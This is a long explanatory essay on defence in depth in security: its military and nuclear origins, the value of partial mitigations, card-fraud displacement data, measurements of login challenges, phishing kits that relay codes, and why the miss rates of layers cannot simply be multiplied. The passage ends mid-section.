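# Defence in depth: when a partial security mitigation is worth having

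## What defence in depth means and where the idea comes from

Defence in depth is the practice of putting several security measures between an attacker and their target, because any one of them may fail. Engineers use the term for computer networks and nuclear power stations, but soldiers used the idea long before either existed.

A clerk in an accounts department gets an email that seems to come from the company's IT desk and asks her to confirm her login. A link in the email leads to a copy of the company's sign-in page on the attacker's server, where she types her password. A few minutes later the attacker signs in as her, opens a shared folder and downloads the payroll file. The email is a phishing message, meaning one that tricks its reader into handing over information or opening something harmful.

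Three measures commonly make this attack harder. An email filter holds back incoming messages that show signs of fraud. A second login factor, such as a code on the clerk's phone, means the password alone is not enough to log in. Limits on what each account may open keep the attacker out of the payroll file if the clerk does not need it.

Each of these defences has gaps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in its guidance for organisations, *Phishing attacks*, that a filter that blocks all suspicious mail loses some genuine messages, while one that moves suspicious mail to a junk folder leaves staff free to click on it there. The copied sign-in page can also ask for the phone code, which the attacker can enter on the real page before it expires. The limits on the clerk's account do not protect payroll if the clerk's job requires access to it.

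### The vocabulary, on this example

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. Here, the flaw is that the company identifies its staff by a secret they can give away to a stranger. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm, in this case the combination of the email, the copied page and the attacker's sign-in. An *attack class* is a group of attacks that work the same way and that defenders can stop the same way. Collecting passwords with a copied page is one class. Sending an attachment that installs malicious software (malware) on the clerk's computer is another, and the phone code does not stop the installation.

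A *mitigation* is a measure that makes an attack fail, take more effort or do less damage without removing the underlying flaw. The filter, the phone code and the account limits are all mitigations, because the clerk can still give away her password with all three in place. Each is a *partial mitigation* because it stops only some classes of attack, or stops a class only some of the time. When the same attack has to get past several mitigations, each of them is a *layer*.

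*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of attacks that a layer, or a group of layers, stops. The *miss rate* is the share that a layer lets through. Both depend on which attacks are in the set. For example, a filter may stop nearly all of last month's mass mailings but very few emails written for one particular clerk.

NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024) gives figures from a real campaign. A financial company with about 4,000 staff received 1,800 well-written emails that posed as urgent invoices and carried variants of the Dridex malware. The attackers wanted to infect machines, not collect passwords on a copied page, so the obstacles differed from those in the clerk's case.

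| Obstacle | Emails that reached it | Stopped | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | 1,800 | 1,750 | 50 | 2.8% |
| Staff who ignored or reported the email | 50 | 36 | 14 | 28% |
| Up-to-date software on the device | 14 | 13 | 1 | 7.1% |

One email in 1,800 led to an infection, so the *joint miss rate* (the share that gets through every layer) was about 0.06%. Multiplying the three miss rates gives the same figure only because each rate counts just the emails that got past the earlier layers. Nobody knows how many of the 1,750 blocked emails the staff would have recognised, so their miss rate without the filter might not have been 28%. Multiplying miss rates that were measured separately may not give the joint miss rate, because layers can fail together.

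### Giving ground

The phrase had a more specific military meaning. An army that puts everything into its front line is in trouble as soon as the enemy breaks through at one point. Defence in depth spreads troops and fortifications well behind the front and lets the attackers take lightly held ground. As they advance, they lose men and time, their supply lines stretch and their flanks are exposed. Once the attack has lost momentum, the defenders strike back. In the First World War, the German army replaced the continuous front trench with a zone of strongpoints hundreds of yards deep. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army wore down a German offensive across several prepared lines, then launched counter-attacks that led to an advance of hundreds of miles.

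### Barriers around a reactor

Nuclear engineers took over the phrase for a problem that mostly doesn't involve an enemy. The standard account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Early designers put physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment structure.

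The experts thought that barriers alone could not give enough assurance, because nothing protected the barriers themselves. Designers therefore added levels of protection, eventually five. Cautious design and good construction prevent faults. Control systems catch abnormal operation early. Engineered safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for, and accident management limits those they did not plan for. If radioactive material escapes anyway, emergency measures outside the plant, such as sheltering and evacuation, reduce the harm. When one level fails, the next takes over. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 both expanded the scheme's coverage of severe accidents, human error and emergency planning.

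The experts called the independence of the levels a key element. They worried about fires, floods and earthquakes because these can start an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time. They also said that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. The scheme is still in use, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

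Computer security borrowed much of this reasoning. One large difference is that attackers, unlike floods and pipe breaks, respond to defences and can look for a route that every layer misses.

### Computer networks

By the mid-1990s the term appeared in security handbooks. The *Defense in Depth* section of *Building Internet Firewalls*, a 1995 manual on devices that filter traffic between networks, told readers not to depend on one mechanism, however strong, and compared the principle to a front door with both a doorknob lock and a deadbolt. It said that a determined enough attacker can breach any security, so a defender should aim to raise the risk and cost until likely attackers no longer find the attempt worthwhile.

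The US military then made the idea official. Around 2000, Department of Defense policy required a defence-in-depth strategy for its networks, and in February 2000 the Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military officers, issued an illustrated brochure about it. The best-known statement of the idea is *Defense in Depth*, a short paper from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The paper is undated but cites a glossary from September 2000.

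The NSA argued that even the best security products have weaknesses, so an adversary will eventually find one to exploit. It therefore recommended putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target. Each should present a "unique" obstacle and detect attacks as well as block them, so that the adversary's risk of discovery grows. The agency named two lines of defence for each of five classes of attack. Against a malicious insider, for example, the first line was physical security and staff vetting, and the second was access controls and audit records. Against tampering with software before delivery, the first was trusted development and distribution, and the second was integrity checks while the program runs.

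The NSA's worked example fits the argument less well. The agency recommended nested firewalls, one at the outer edge of a network and one further in. Both are the same kind of device, so the inner one is a unique obstacle only if its rules differ enough from the outer one's. The agency did note that inner firewalls can apply finer rules.

### The castle and its two readings

The Joint Staff explained defence in depth with a medieval castle, which has been the usual illustration ever since. The brochure traces the castle's development from an 11th-century wooden keep on a mound, which was vulnerable to fire, to a 13th-century fortress with a moat, two rings of wall and a strong gatehouse.

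A moat, however, is a poor illustration of the military doctrine of defence in depth, in which the defender expects to lose the forward positions and gets time in return. Moat, wall and keep are barriers that an attacker must all cross to reach the people inside, and the garrison does not plan to let him past the moat. The two readings call for different measurements. The natural measure for barriers is the share of attacks that gets past all of them, while for yielded ground it is how long the attack takes, what resources it uses up, and what the defender does in the meantime.

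In its castle analogy, the Joint Staff faulted the 12th-century stone keep as too passive, praised designs that let the garrison fight back, and likened counter-attacks on an enemy's computers to sorties from the gate. An army can plan for such counter-attacks, but a bank or a hospital generally cannot.

Prescott Small's *Defense in Depth* (2011), a paper for the security training organisation SANS that shares its title with the NSA's, bases its criticism on this point. Small argued that the military strategy works because an attacker weakens with distance from home and because the defender finally destroys the attacking force. Neither condition holds on a network. Distance doesn't weaken an intruder, and a company that hits back would break the law and probably provoke worse attacks. In his view, computer security practises only one component of the strategy, "layered defense", and calls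 it defence in depth. He objected to the practice as well as the name, because defenders exhaust themselves maintaining layers while attackers lose nothing by trying again.

Small is right about the vocabulary, but his evidence that layering fails is much weaker. He lists 2011 breaches at Sony, RSA, Citigroup and others, and points out that successful attacks kept increasing during decades when layering was the dominant practice. But the number of machines online and the value of their data were increasing too, and he offers no comparison with organisations that had fewer layers. His replacement, "sustained cyber-siege defense", is also a form of layering, since it depends on overlapping products that catch what others miss, though it puts more emphasis on variety and on stopping stolen data from leaving.

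Some of the military meaning survives in ordinary practice. In the Dridex campaign, staff reports of 25 of the emails gave the company its first sign that the attack had got past the filter. When the one infected device tried to contact the malware's operator, the company detected and blocked the connection, and it cleaned the device within a few hours. The defenders did not counter-attack, but they gained time and used it. Small would answer that an attacker thrown out of a network just tries something new, and for most organisations that is true.

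### Perimeters, backups and repairs

Defence in depth is easy to confuse with other arrangements that have strong or numerous defences. The most common of these is a single perimeter. In *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, Bill Cheswick (1990) described the one that AT&T had relied on as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". One gateway machine protected the company's internal network, and a sweep of 1,300 machines behind it at Bell Labs had found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. The gateway kept out the Internet worm of 1988, a program that spread itself from machine to machine. But AT&T was also lucky, because it had a second, unguarded link that the worm did not reach in time.

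Cheswick's new design used two machines in a row. He assumed that an intruder might take complete control of the outer one, so he let the inner one offer it only a few narrow services. An attacker now had to beat two different obstacles. AT&T also ran a second gateway of similar design elsewhere, but this added no depth, since an attacker needed to get through only one gateway.

A second copy of an email filter, with the same rules, misses the same emails. Nuclear engineers therefore treat redundancy and diversity as separate design principles. A spare pump helps when the first one wears out, but only a different kind of equipment guards against a design mistake that both pumps share. The Joint Staff gave the same warning about repeating one method on successive barriers. Repetition still has some use. *Building Internet Firewalls* notes that administrators often set a second traffic filter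 to reject what the first should already have rejected, which helps if someone has misconfigured the first, but not against traffic that both filters accept by design.

Removing a flaw, where possible, is better than any of these mitigations. The up-to-date software in the Dridex case was strictly a repair, because on 13 devices the malware met software that no longer had the flaws it needed. A repair defeats every exploit of that flaw, including ones nobody has written yet, whereas a filter has to recognise each attempt. But a company can repair only the flaws it knows about, the company in the Dridex case had missed at least one device, and no patch exists for a clerk's readiness to trust a convincing sign-in page. So it makes sense to use both. For a machine that should not receive mail, the firewall handbook's advice was to filter out the mail traffic and also remove the mail programs.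 The nuclear experts were stricter about priority, saying that a plant's ability to manage an accident is no excuse for defects in its design.

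## The argument for counting a partial mitigation

The company in the phishing example cannot stop a clerk from trusting a convincing sign-in page, so it has to choose among imperfect measures. The usual argument for adding one, that some protection is better than none, is often right, but a measure adds nothing if it stops only what another layer already stops. Whether a measure helps depends on the attackers and on the other layers.

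### Three ways of being partial

Some mitigations stop only certain classes of attack. The phone code, for example, does nothing against a malicious attachment. Both defenders and attackers can know about such a gap in advance.

Other mitigations work against a class of attack only some of the time. The filter in the Dridex campaign was one, and nobody could know beforehand which emails would get past it. The value of such a measure depends partly on how many attempts the attackers can make.

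A mitigation can also reduce the damage after a break-in. The limits on the clerk's account stop no break-ins, so by that count their coverage is zero, but an intruder who reaches one folder does less harm than one who reaches them all. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, by the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, gives the example of an electronic purse, a smart card that holds money. If someone breaks a card and raises its balance, the operator can notice the inconsistent spending and send every card reader a list of card numbers to refuse, so the fraud works only for a short time.

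Total harm is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per success. The phone code and the email filter lower the share that succeed. Account limits and card blacklists lower the average loss, so a defender who looks only at coverage will undervalue them.

### The five premises

The argument for adding a partial mitigation needs five premises. A different objection attacks each of them.

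| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. No complete fix is available now. | The defender should repair the flaw instead. |
| 2. The attacker has to meet this layer. | Attackers pick the weakest link, which is somewhere else. |
| 3. The layer stops some attacks that the other layers miss. | It duplicates the other layers, or fails whenever they fail. |
| 4. Attackers cannot switch to another route at no cost. | The attacks move elsewhere and the total stays the same. |
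| 5. The gain exceeds the costs and side effects. | The layer costs too much, gets in users' way or creates false assurance. |

A partial mitigation adds nothing if attackers never encounter it or if it only repeats what other layers do. If attackers can freely switch to another method, it helps at first and then stops helping. A repair is usually better than a mitigation, but a company that has to wait eight months for a patch can use a mitigation in the meantime.

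People often count layers without asking these questions. In *Layered Security*, Roger Johnston (2010), who tested security systems for weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, disputes the common belief that four layers are always better than one.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a company tests two layers against the same 100 attacks. Layer A stops 60 and layer B stops 30. B's *marginal coverage* is the share of attacks that B stops and A misses, so it depends on how many of B's 30 A also stops.

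| Overlap | Stopped by both | Added by B | Still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A already stops everything that B stops | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| A and B are independent | 18 | 12 | 28 |
| A and B stop entirely different attacks | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Independence means that B does equally well against the attacks A stops and the attacks A misses. B stops 30% of all attacks, so it stops 12 of the 40 that get past A. Layers often share weaknesses, so a company should test for independence before relying on that figure.

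In every row of the table, B stops 30 attacks on its own, but adding it reduces the number of successful attacks by 0%, 30% or 75%, depending on the overlap. B's solo figure is therefore only an upper limit on the number of additional attacks it can stop.

Comparing layers by how many attacks each stops alone can also rank them in the wrong order. If layer C stops only 15 attacks, but all of them get past A, it adds 15. That is more than an independent B adds, even though B stops twice as many on its own. To find each layer's marginal coverage, the company has to record which attacks each layer stopped, not only how many.

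The example assumes that every attacker meets B and that a stopped attacker gives up. If B is independent of A but guards a route that only half of the attackers use, it stops an additional 6 attacks in 100 instead of 12. If two of those six attackers then switch to a method that neither layer stops, B leaves the company with 4 fewer successful attacks in 100.

### The weakest-link objection

The best-known objection is that an attacker can go around the added layer. In *Secrets and Lies*, Bruce Schneier recalls that the weak points he found as a cryptography consultant were always in the hardware, software, networks or people, never in the mathematics, and that a bad password could make excellent cryptography irrelevant. He concluded that security is a chain, "only as secure as the weakest link". If he is right, strengthening any other link is a waste of money.

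Cormac Herley (2016) of Microsoft Research set out the model behind this view in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. One defender faces one attacker, who tries one method after another until something works. The defender is safe only if she blocks every method, so blocking nine out of ten is worth no more than blocking none. Herley quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson on this result, "There's no resting place on the road to perfection." In this model, almost every security measure has a marginal benefit of zero.

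The chain comparison misdescribes many real systems because it assumes that an attacker has to defeat only one of the defences. Hoepman's counter-example is a house with a burglar alarm and locks on every door and window. A burglar needs to get through only one door or window, but he has to deal with the alarm whichever way he comes in. The house is therefore as secure as its weakest lock and the alarm combined. A better front-door lock adds nothing while the back door is easy to force, but even an unreliable alarm makes every route harder, including the easiest.

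The position of a measure matters more than the number of measures. TaoSecurity's *Mesh vs Chain* (2007) quotes the security engineer Nate Lawson, who made a similar distinction between a mesh and a chain. In a chain, each check relies on the results of the others, so one failure defeats them all. In a mesh, the checks overlap enough that security holds after an attacker defeats one or more of them. By this standard, a file server that trusts anyone past the firewall is a link in a chain, however many other devices are in front of it.

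The objection is therefore right about layers that attackers can bypass. If the clerk's company demands a phone code on its main sign-in page but still runs an old mail server that accepts a password alone, the code does not hinder an attacker who knows about the old server. The company can check for this before it spends any money by listing the ways into an account and noting which ones the new measure covers.

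Herley replies that a model of one defender and one determined attacker cannot describe two billion internet users, because there are not two billion attackers. Even with two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each. The model also cannot explain why most people escape regular harm even though they ignore most security advice.

Criminals who want money have to make a profit on average, including the attacks that fail. Some attacks, such as mass phishing, cost little more to aim at a million people than at a thousand. Others cost about the same for each new victim. An earlier Microsoft Research report, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives the example of a bank customer whose account would open to anyone who knew her dog's name. An attacker could find out one dog's name, but finding out a million would cost far more than the information is worth.

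Such attackers also have to work out whom to attack. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. Herley calculates that the attacker must then find signs that are 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. As profitable victims become rarer, the attacker can identify a smaller fraction of them. On this reasoning, a mitigation that protects only some users also helps some who never adopted it, because it makes the remaining targets harder to find. This does not apply to attacks that need no selection, such as a script that tries leaked passwords on every account.

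Herley limits the argument to financial crime, and he accepts the older model for systems that need very high assurance. An intelligence service that wants one dissident's email does not care about average profit. The work an attack takes can also fall. Herley classed phishing messages written for one person as too laborious to send in bulk, but BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write in a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals now use AI to personalise and automate their attacks. UK Finance is the trade body for British banks, and the two firms sell fraud detection, but it is plausible that AI has reduced the work.

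### Displacement and payment cards

A defence can also move attacks somewhere else, which is called *displacement*. This could undermine the premise that attackers cannot switch routes without extra effort or expense. Payment cards are a good test case because central banks and the card industry publish fraud figures.

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who reads it once can copy it onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied stripe useless at a terminal that requires the chip. But the chip does nothing when someone types a stolen card number into a website, which the industry calls card-not-present or remote fraud.

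US shops and banks moved to chip cards from 2015. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, written for the US central bank, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found that the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4% between 2015 and 2016. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that counterfeit fraud fell over the same year, while remote fraud rose by more than a third. The table also gives British figures, which show the long run rather than the switch itself because the UK had adopted chips years earlier.

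| | US 2015 | US 2016 | UK 2016 | UK 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.0bn | $2.6bn | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases | $3.4bn | $4.6bn | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud | $7.1bn | $7.5bn | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Fraud per 10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 | £8.40 | £5.70 |

Total card fraud in the US did not fall. In-person fraud of all kinds dropped by $0.8 billion, but remote fraud grew by $1.2 billion, and the rate of fraud per dollar spent hardly changed. Some of the remote growth came from people shopping more online. The totals and rates that Gerdes and colleagues give imply that remote card spending rose by about 11%, which would have added roughly $0.4 billion of fraud at the old rate. The remaining $0.8 billion is about the same as the fall in in-person fraud, so thieves may have moved almost all of that fraud online within a year. The match could also be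 a coincidence, since the totals do not show who committed the fraud.

Over a longer period the US record is worse. In its report on Regulation II, which limits debit card interchange fees, the Federal Reserve put fraud losses at $7.80 per $10,000 of debit spending in 2011 and $17.63 in 2023. Remote payments grew from 9.6% of all debit payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. They have a higher fraud rate than in-person payments, so this shift alone would have raised the average fraud rate.

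The chips were also less effective against counterfeiting in the US than elsewhere. In a February 2026 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the central bank, Fumiko Hayashi calculated that the counterfeit fraud rate for ordinary debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not fall between 2015 and 2021. In 2023 those networks lost about $14 to in-person fraud for every $10,000 spent in person, against $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area, counting credit and debit cards together. This is probably because US cards kept their magnetic stripes and some terminals still accepted them, so thieves could avoid the chip. The British figures fit this explanation, since UK Finance reports that criminals typically use counterfeit British cards in countries that have not yet upgraded to chips.

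The UK figures are more favourable to partial mitigations. Counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between 2016 and 2025, and UK Finance attributes the decline, which began in 2008, to the spread of chips. Remote fraud rose to £506 million in 2018 and then fell back to about where it started. Total card fraud fell by 4% in cash terms and by about a third as a share of spending. Banks introduced many other measures in those years, so chips explain only part of the fall. But if thieves could switch freely to other kinds of card fraud, the total should not have fallen relative to spending.

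In 2020, European law added a layer for remote purchases by requiring strong customer authentication, which means two separate proofs of identity such as a password and a code on a phone. In their *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found less fraud on card payments that had gone through this check. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not apply. Foreign sellers may be riskier for other reasons, so the check probably does not explain the whole difference.

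In the UK, criminals responded by tricking cardholders into reading out their one-time codes. Remote fraud cases rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses barely changed. UK Finance attributes the lower average partly to the codes. Smaller online purchases may also have contributed. The average remote debit payment in the US has shrunk since 2009, though by much less.

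Other criminals now persuade people to send the money themselves, which no check on the payer's identity can stop. In Europe, total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on bank transfers, mostly because scammers had tricked them into paying. In Britain, losses from unauthorised payments fell from £784 million in 2020 to £703 million in 2025, but losses from payments that victims made themselves rose from £421 million to £576 million. The combined British total rose by 6%, well below inflation.

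The same thing happened within these scams. Some criminals divert a payment meant for a solicitor or a supplier, and banks can catch some of these diversions by checking whether the account name matches the intended payee. Diverted payments fell from more than half of losses to these scams in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams reached record levels. A name check finds nothing wrong in these scams because the victim pays the person they mean to pay. UK Finance warns that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to report them, so the timing of the change is uncertain.

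Switching does seem to make criminals work harder, since winning a victim's trust takes more effort than copying a magnetic stripe. But the new method can also pay more. The average remote purchase fraud cost £132 in 2025, while the average scam in which the victim made the payment cost about £2,300.

### Google's measurements of login checks

Login checks provide a more direct test, because a company can see what happens to each attempt. Google, for instance, asks for further proof of identity when a sign-in looks suspicious, such as one from a new country. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often each kind of check stopped hijackers.

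The researchers used sign-in records from February to May 2018 and three groups of attackers. The largest sample was 300,000 attempts by bots, which try leaked or guessed passwords. Another 50,867 attempts came from phishers who had a victim's real password. The smallest sample was 453 attempts against 214 accounts by attackers who had singled out particular people. The researchers counted a check as successful whenever the attacker did not pass it, including when the attacker gave up.

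| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% (±28) | 10% | – |
| Giving the phone number on the account | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
| Code sent by SMS | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% (±7) | – |
| Prompt to approve on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
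| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | – |

Brackets give error margins above five percentage points, and a dash means there were fewer than ten cases. A security key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps. Only two of the targeted attacks encountered a security key, and both failed.

A coverage figure can depend heavily on the set of attacks. For example, the question about the last sign-in location would stop about 91 of 100 attackers if 90 were bots and 10 were phishers, but about 19 if 10 were bots and 90 were phishers.

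Google rejects a wrong password without showing a check, so the phishers in this column had already got past the password. The phishing column therefore gives the share of attacks missed by the password that each check stopped, which a solo figure does not show.

Google also stopped attackers from choosing a weaker check. If an account has a linked phone, Google offers only device-based checks, even after someone fails one. Otherwise a phisher could have chosen the location question, and the 96% figure for SMS codes would have meant little.

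Some bots only test whether a password works and never try to pass the check, so the bot figures overstate how well the defence works. Google could also study only the attacks that its own intelligence had found. Measured by account, including accounts that never received a check, the system stopped 92% of phishing attacks and more than 99.99% of bot attacks.

The checks made signing in harder for legitimate users, which bears on the premise that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Google's *New research* (2019), a public summary, explains that the company does not require a check at every sign-in because 38% of users in an experiment did not have their phone with them when asked. About half of legitimate users failed a check at first, although 97% got into their accounts soon afterwards.

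The study also found that switching to a better method of attack was expensive. Criminal groups asked for about $750 to break into one chosen account, and they sometimes kept trying for more than a month. Google estimated that one user in a million faced attackers of this kind. A bot operator who encounters an SMS code cannot afford to spend that much money and time on every account.

### Phishing that relays the code

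In 2018, phishers passed 4% of the SMS checks and 1% of the phone prompts. Doerfler and colleagues thought most of these phishers had relayed the codes or prompts through their victims. Criminals have since started renting out tools for relaying.

The method is the same as in the clerk's case, except that software does the attacker's part and immediately passes the clerk's password and phone code to the real service. If the service sends a prompt to her phone instead, she approves it, thinking the sign-in is her own. The service then issues a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, and the attacker saves it. Changing the password later does not lock the attacker out unless someone also cancels the open sessions.

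One such kit, Tycoon2FA, appeared in August 2023. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) reports that it rented for $120 for ten days, and that its customers sent tens of millions of messages a month, which reached more than 500,000 organisations. According to Microsoft, its customers could get past nearly all the common second factors, including SMS codes, one-time passcodes and push notifications. Microsoft worked with Europol, the EU's police agency, and other partners to disrupt the service. Microsoft thinks Tycoon2FA probably became popular because of earlier action against two rival services, which is another case of displacement.

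Relaying continued after the disruption. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) analyses a campaign that used fake notices about code-of-conduct breaches to lead staff to a relayed sign-in. The campaign targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations between 14 and 16 April 2026, according to the trade publication Expert Insights in *Microsoft Flags Code-of-Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting 35,000 Users Across 26 Countries* (2026). *Hijacking Corporate Sessions*, by the security company DomainTools, covers another kit, active since at least December 2025, and concludes that traditional second factors offer no defence against it.

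These message counts and software descriptions show that Google's 2018 figures of 96% and 99% describe a time before cheap relaying, but they do not give the share of relayed sign-ins that succeed, so they cannot supply new figures. They also show that relaying defeats SMS codes, app codes and prompts in the same way, so asking for an app code on top of an SMS code adds almost nothing against it. Any of the three still stops a bot that has only a leaked password, and Google said in 2019 that most hijacking attempts came from bots.

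With a passkey or security key, the user's device holds a secret key that belongs to one web address, and it answers sign-in requests only from that address. A copied page has a different address, so the device gives the attacker nothing to relay, even if the page fools the clerk. Microsoft recommends both against relay kits, while DomainTools says only that they may work. The case for these methods rests more on how they work than on large measurements. Security keys stopped every attack in Google's study, but few attackers encountered one.

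For the clerk's company, a passkey comes close to repairing the original flaw, because it leaves staff no secret to type into a fake page. Where the company can introduce passkeys, it is hard to defend the premise that no complete fix is available for this flaw, or a decision to stay with SMS codes. The company also has to require the passkey, because if the account still accepts SMS codes, an attacker can use the copied page to collect one. Microsoft therefore advises companies to enforce phishing-resistant sign-in for critical applications and for administrators.

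Even then, attackers can abuse device codes, which let people sign in on equipment without a proper keyboard, as Paubox describes in *Procurement phishing campaign steals Microsoft 365 sessions*. The attacker starts a sign-in and sends the victim the short code. The victim types it into Microsoft's genuine login page and unknowingly authorises the attacker's application. Because the address is the right one, a passkey doesn't block the sign-in. The FBI recommends that companies block device-code sign-in except for teams that need it.

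## Why the failure rates of layers cannot simply be multiplied

The failure rates of two layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an email filter misses 1 phishing attack in 100, and a check at sign-in also misses 1 in 100. Together they miss 1 attack in 10,000 only if the sign-in check still misses just 1 in 100 of the attacks that get past the filter.

Multiplying the two failure rates is right only if the layers are independent, meaning that the sign-in check would stop the same share of the attacks that got past the filter as of those the filter blocked. The two rates alone are not enough to tell whether this is true, so anyone who multiplies them is assuming it.

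### Some attacks are harder to stop than others

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and were built independently, simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others.

Suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop and each layer misses 2% of them. The other half are hard, and each layer misses 38% of those. Each layer then misses 20% of attacks overall, so multiplying the rates for two layers gives a joint miss rate of 4%. But even if the layers fail independently within each half, together they miss 0.04% of the easy attacks and 14.4% of the hard ones, or 7.2% of all attacks.

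Multiplying the failure rates underestimates how many attacks get through because the first layer changes the mix of attacks that reach the second. About 95% of the attacks that get past the first layer are hard, so the second layer misses 36% of the attacks that reach it, not 20%. The relative error grows with each added layer.

| Layers | Joint miss rate from multiplying | True joint miss rate |
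|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.15% |

After a few layers almost every surviving attack is a hard one, and each new layer lets through 38% of what is left.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

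Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program. Each input has a difficulty, which is the share of those programmers whose program would get it wrong. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

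The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from input to input. In the example above, it is 3.24 percentage points, and adding it to 4% gives the true 7.2%. The variance is zero, and multiplication is correct, only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

If two coins both land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails together 26% of the time, not the 25% that multiplying would give, because the coins share the same condition on each toss, even though neither influences the other.

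A small variance in difficulty across inputs can matter a great deal when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and assumed that no input makes more than a tenth of programmers' versions fail. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the varying difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate took seventeen versions. They had no data on real programs, so they chose a distribution of difficulty that seemed reasonable.

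Hardware failures can also be correlated. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996), Littlewood gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

In security, the layers correspond to the programs and the attacks to the inputs. Two email filters from rival companies may both catch last month's mass mailing and both miss an email written for one particular clerk. An attack has to get past every layer, so adding a layer cannot raise the joint miss rate, whereas adding versions to a majority vote can make it less reliable if most programmers get the same input wrong. An extra layer can still raise the number of false alarms.

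The result describes an average over randomly chosen pairs. A particular pair can do much better if its members fail on different inputs, and a designer can try to find such a pair on purpose.

### The beta factor

Layers also fail together when a single event disables several of them, such as a flood that reaches both pumps. The nuclear industry led the study of these common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

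The usual model has one extra number, the *beta factor* (β), which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also takes out the other components. If each of two layers misses a share p of attacks, then

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers cases where both layers fail independently. If each layer misses 1%, even a small β noticeably raises the combined failure rate.

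| β | Joint miss rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.108% | 1 in 900 |
| 0.4 | 0.404% | 1 in 250 |

Real equipment has β values of this size. Littlewood cites hardware data with β between 0.07 and 0.4. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists lower values of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment. These figures describe equipment breaking down, so a security team cannot simply apply them to equipment under attack.

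With β at 0.1, shared causes account for over nine-tenths of the joint miss rate. A third layer exposed to the same causes would lower that rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Cutting both layers' miss rates tenfold would cut the joint rate about tenfold, not the hundredfold that multiplication suggests.

Even that may be optimistic, because the model assumes that β stays the same as the layers improve. Littlewood points out that the usual ways of improving a component might mostly remove its individual faults and leave the shared ones, which would raise β. He found little hard evidence either way.

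### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and a program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

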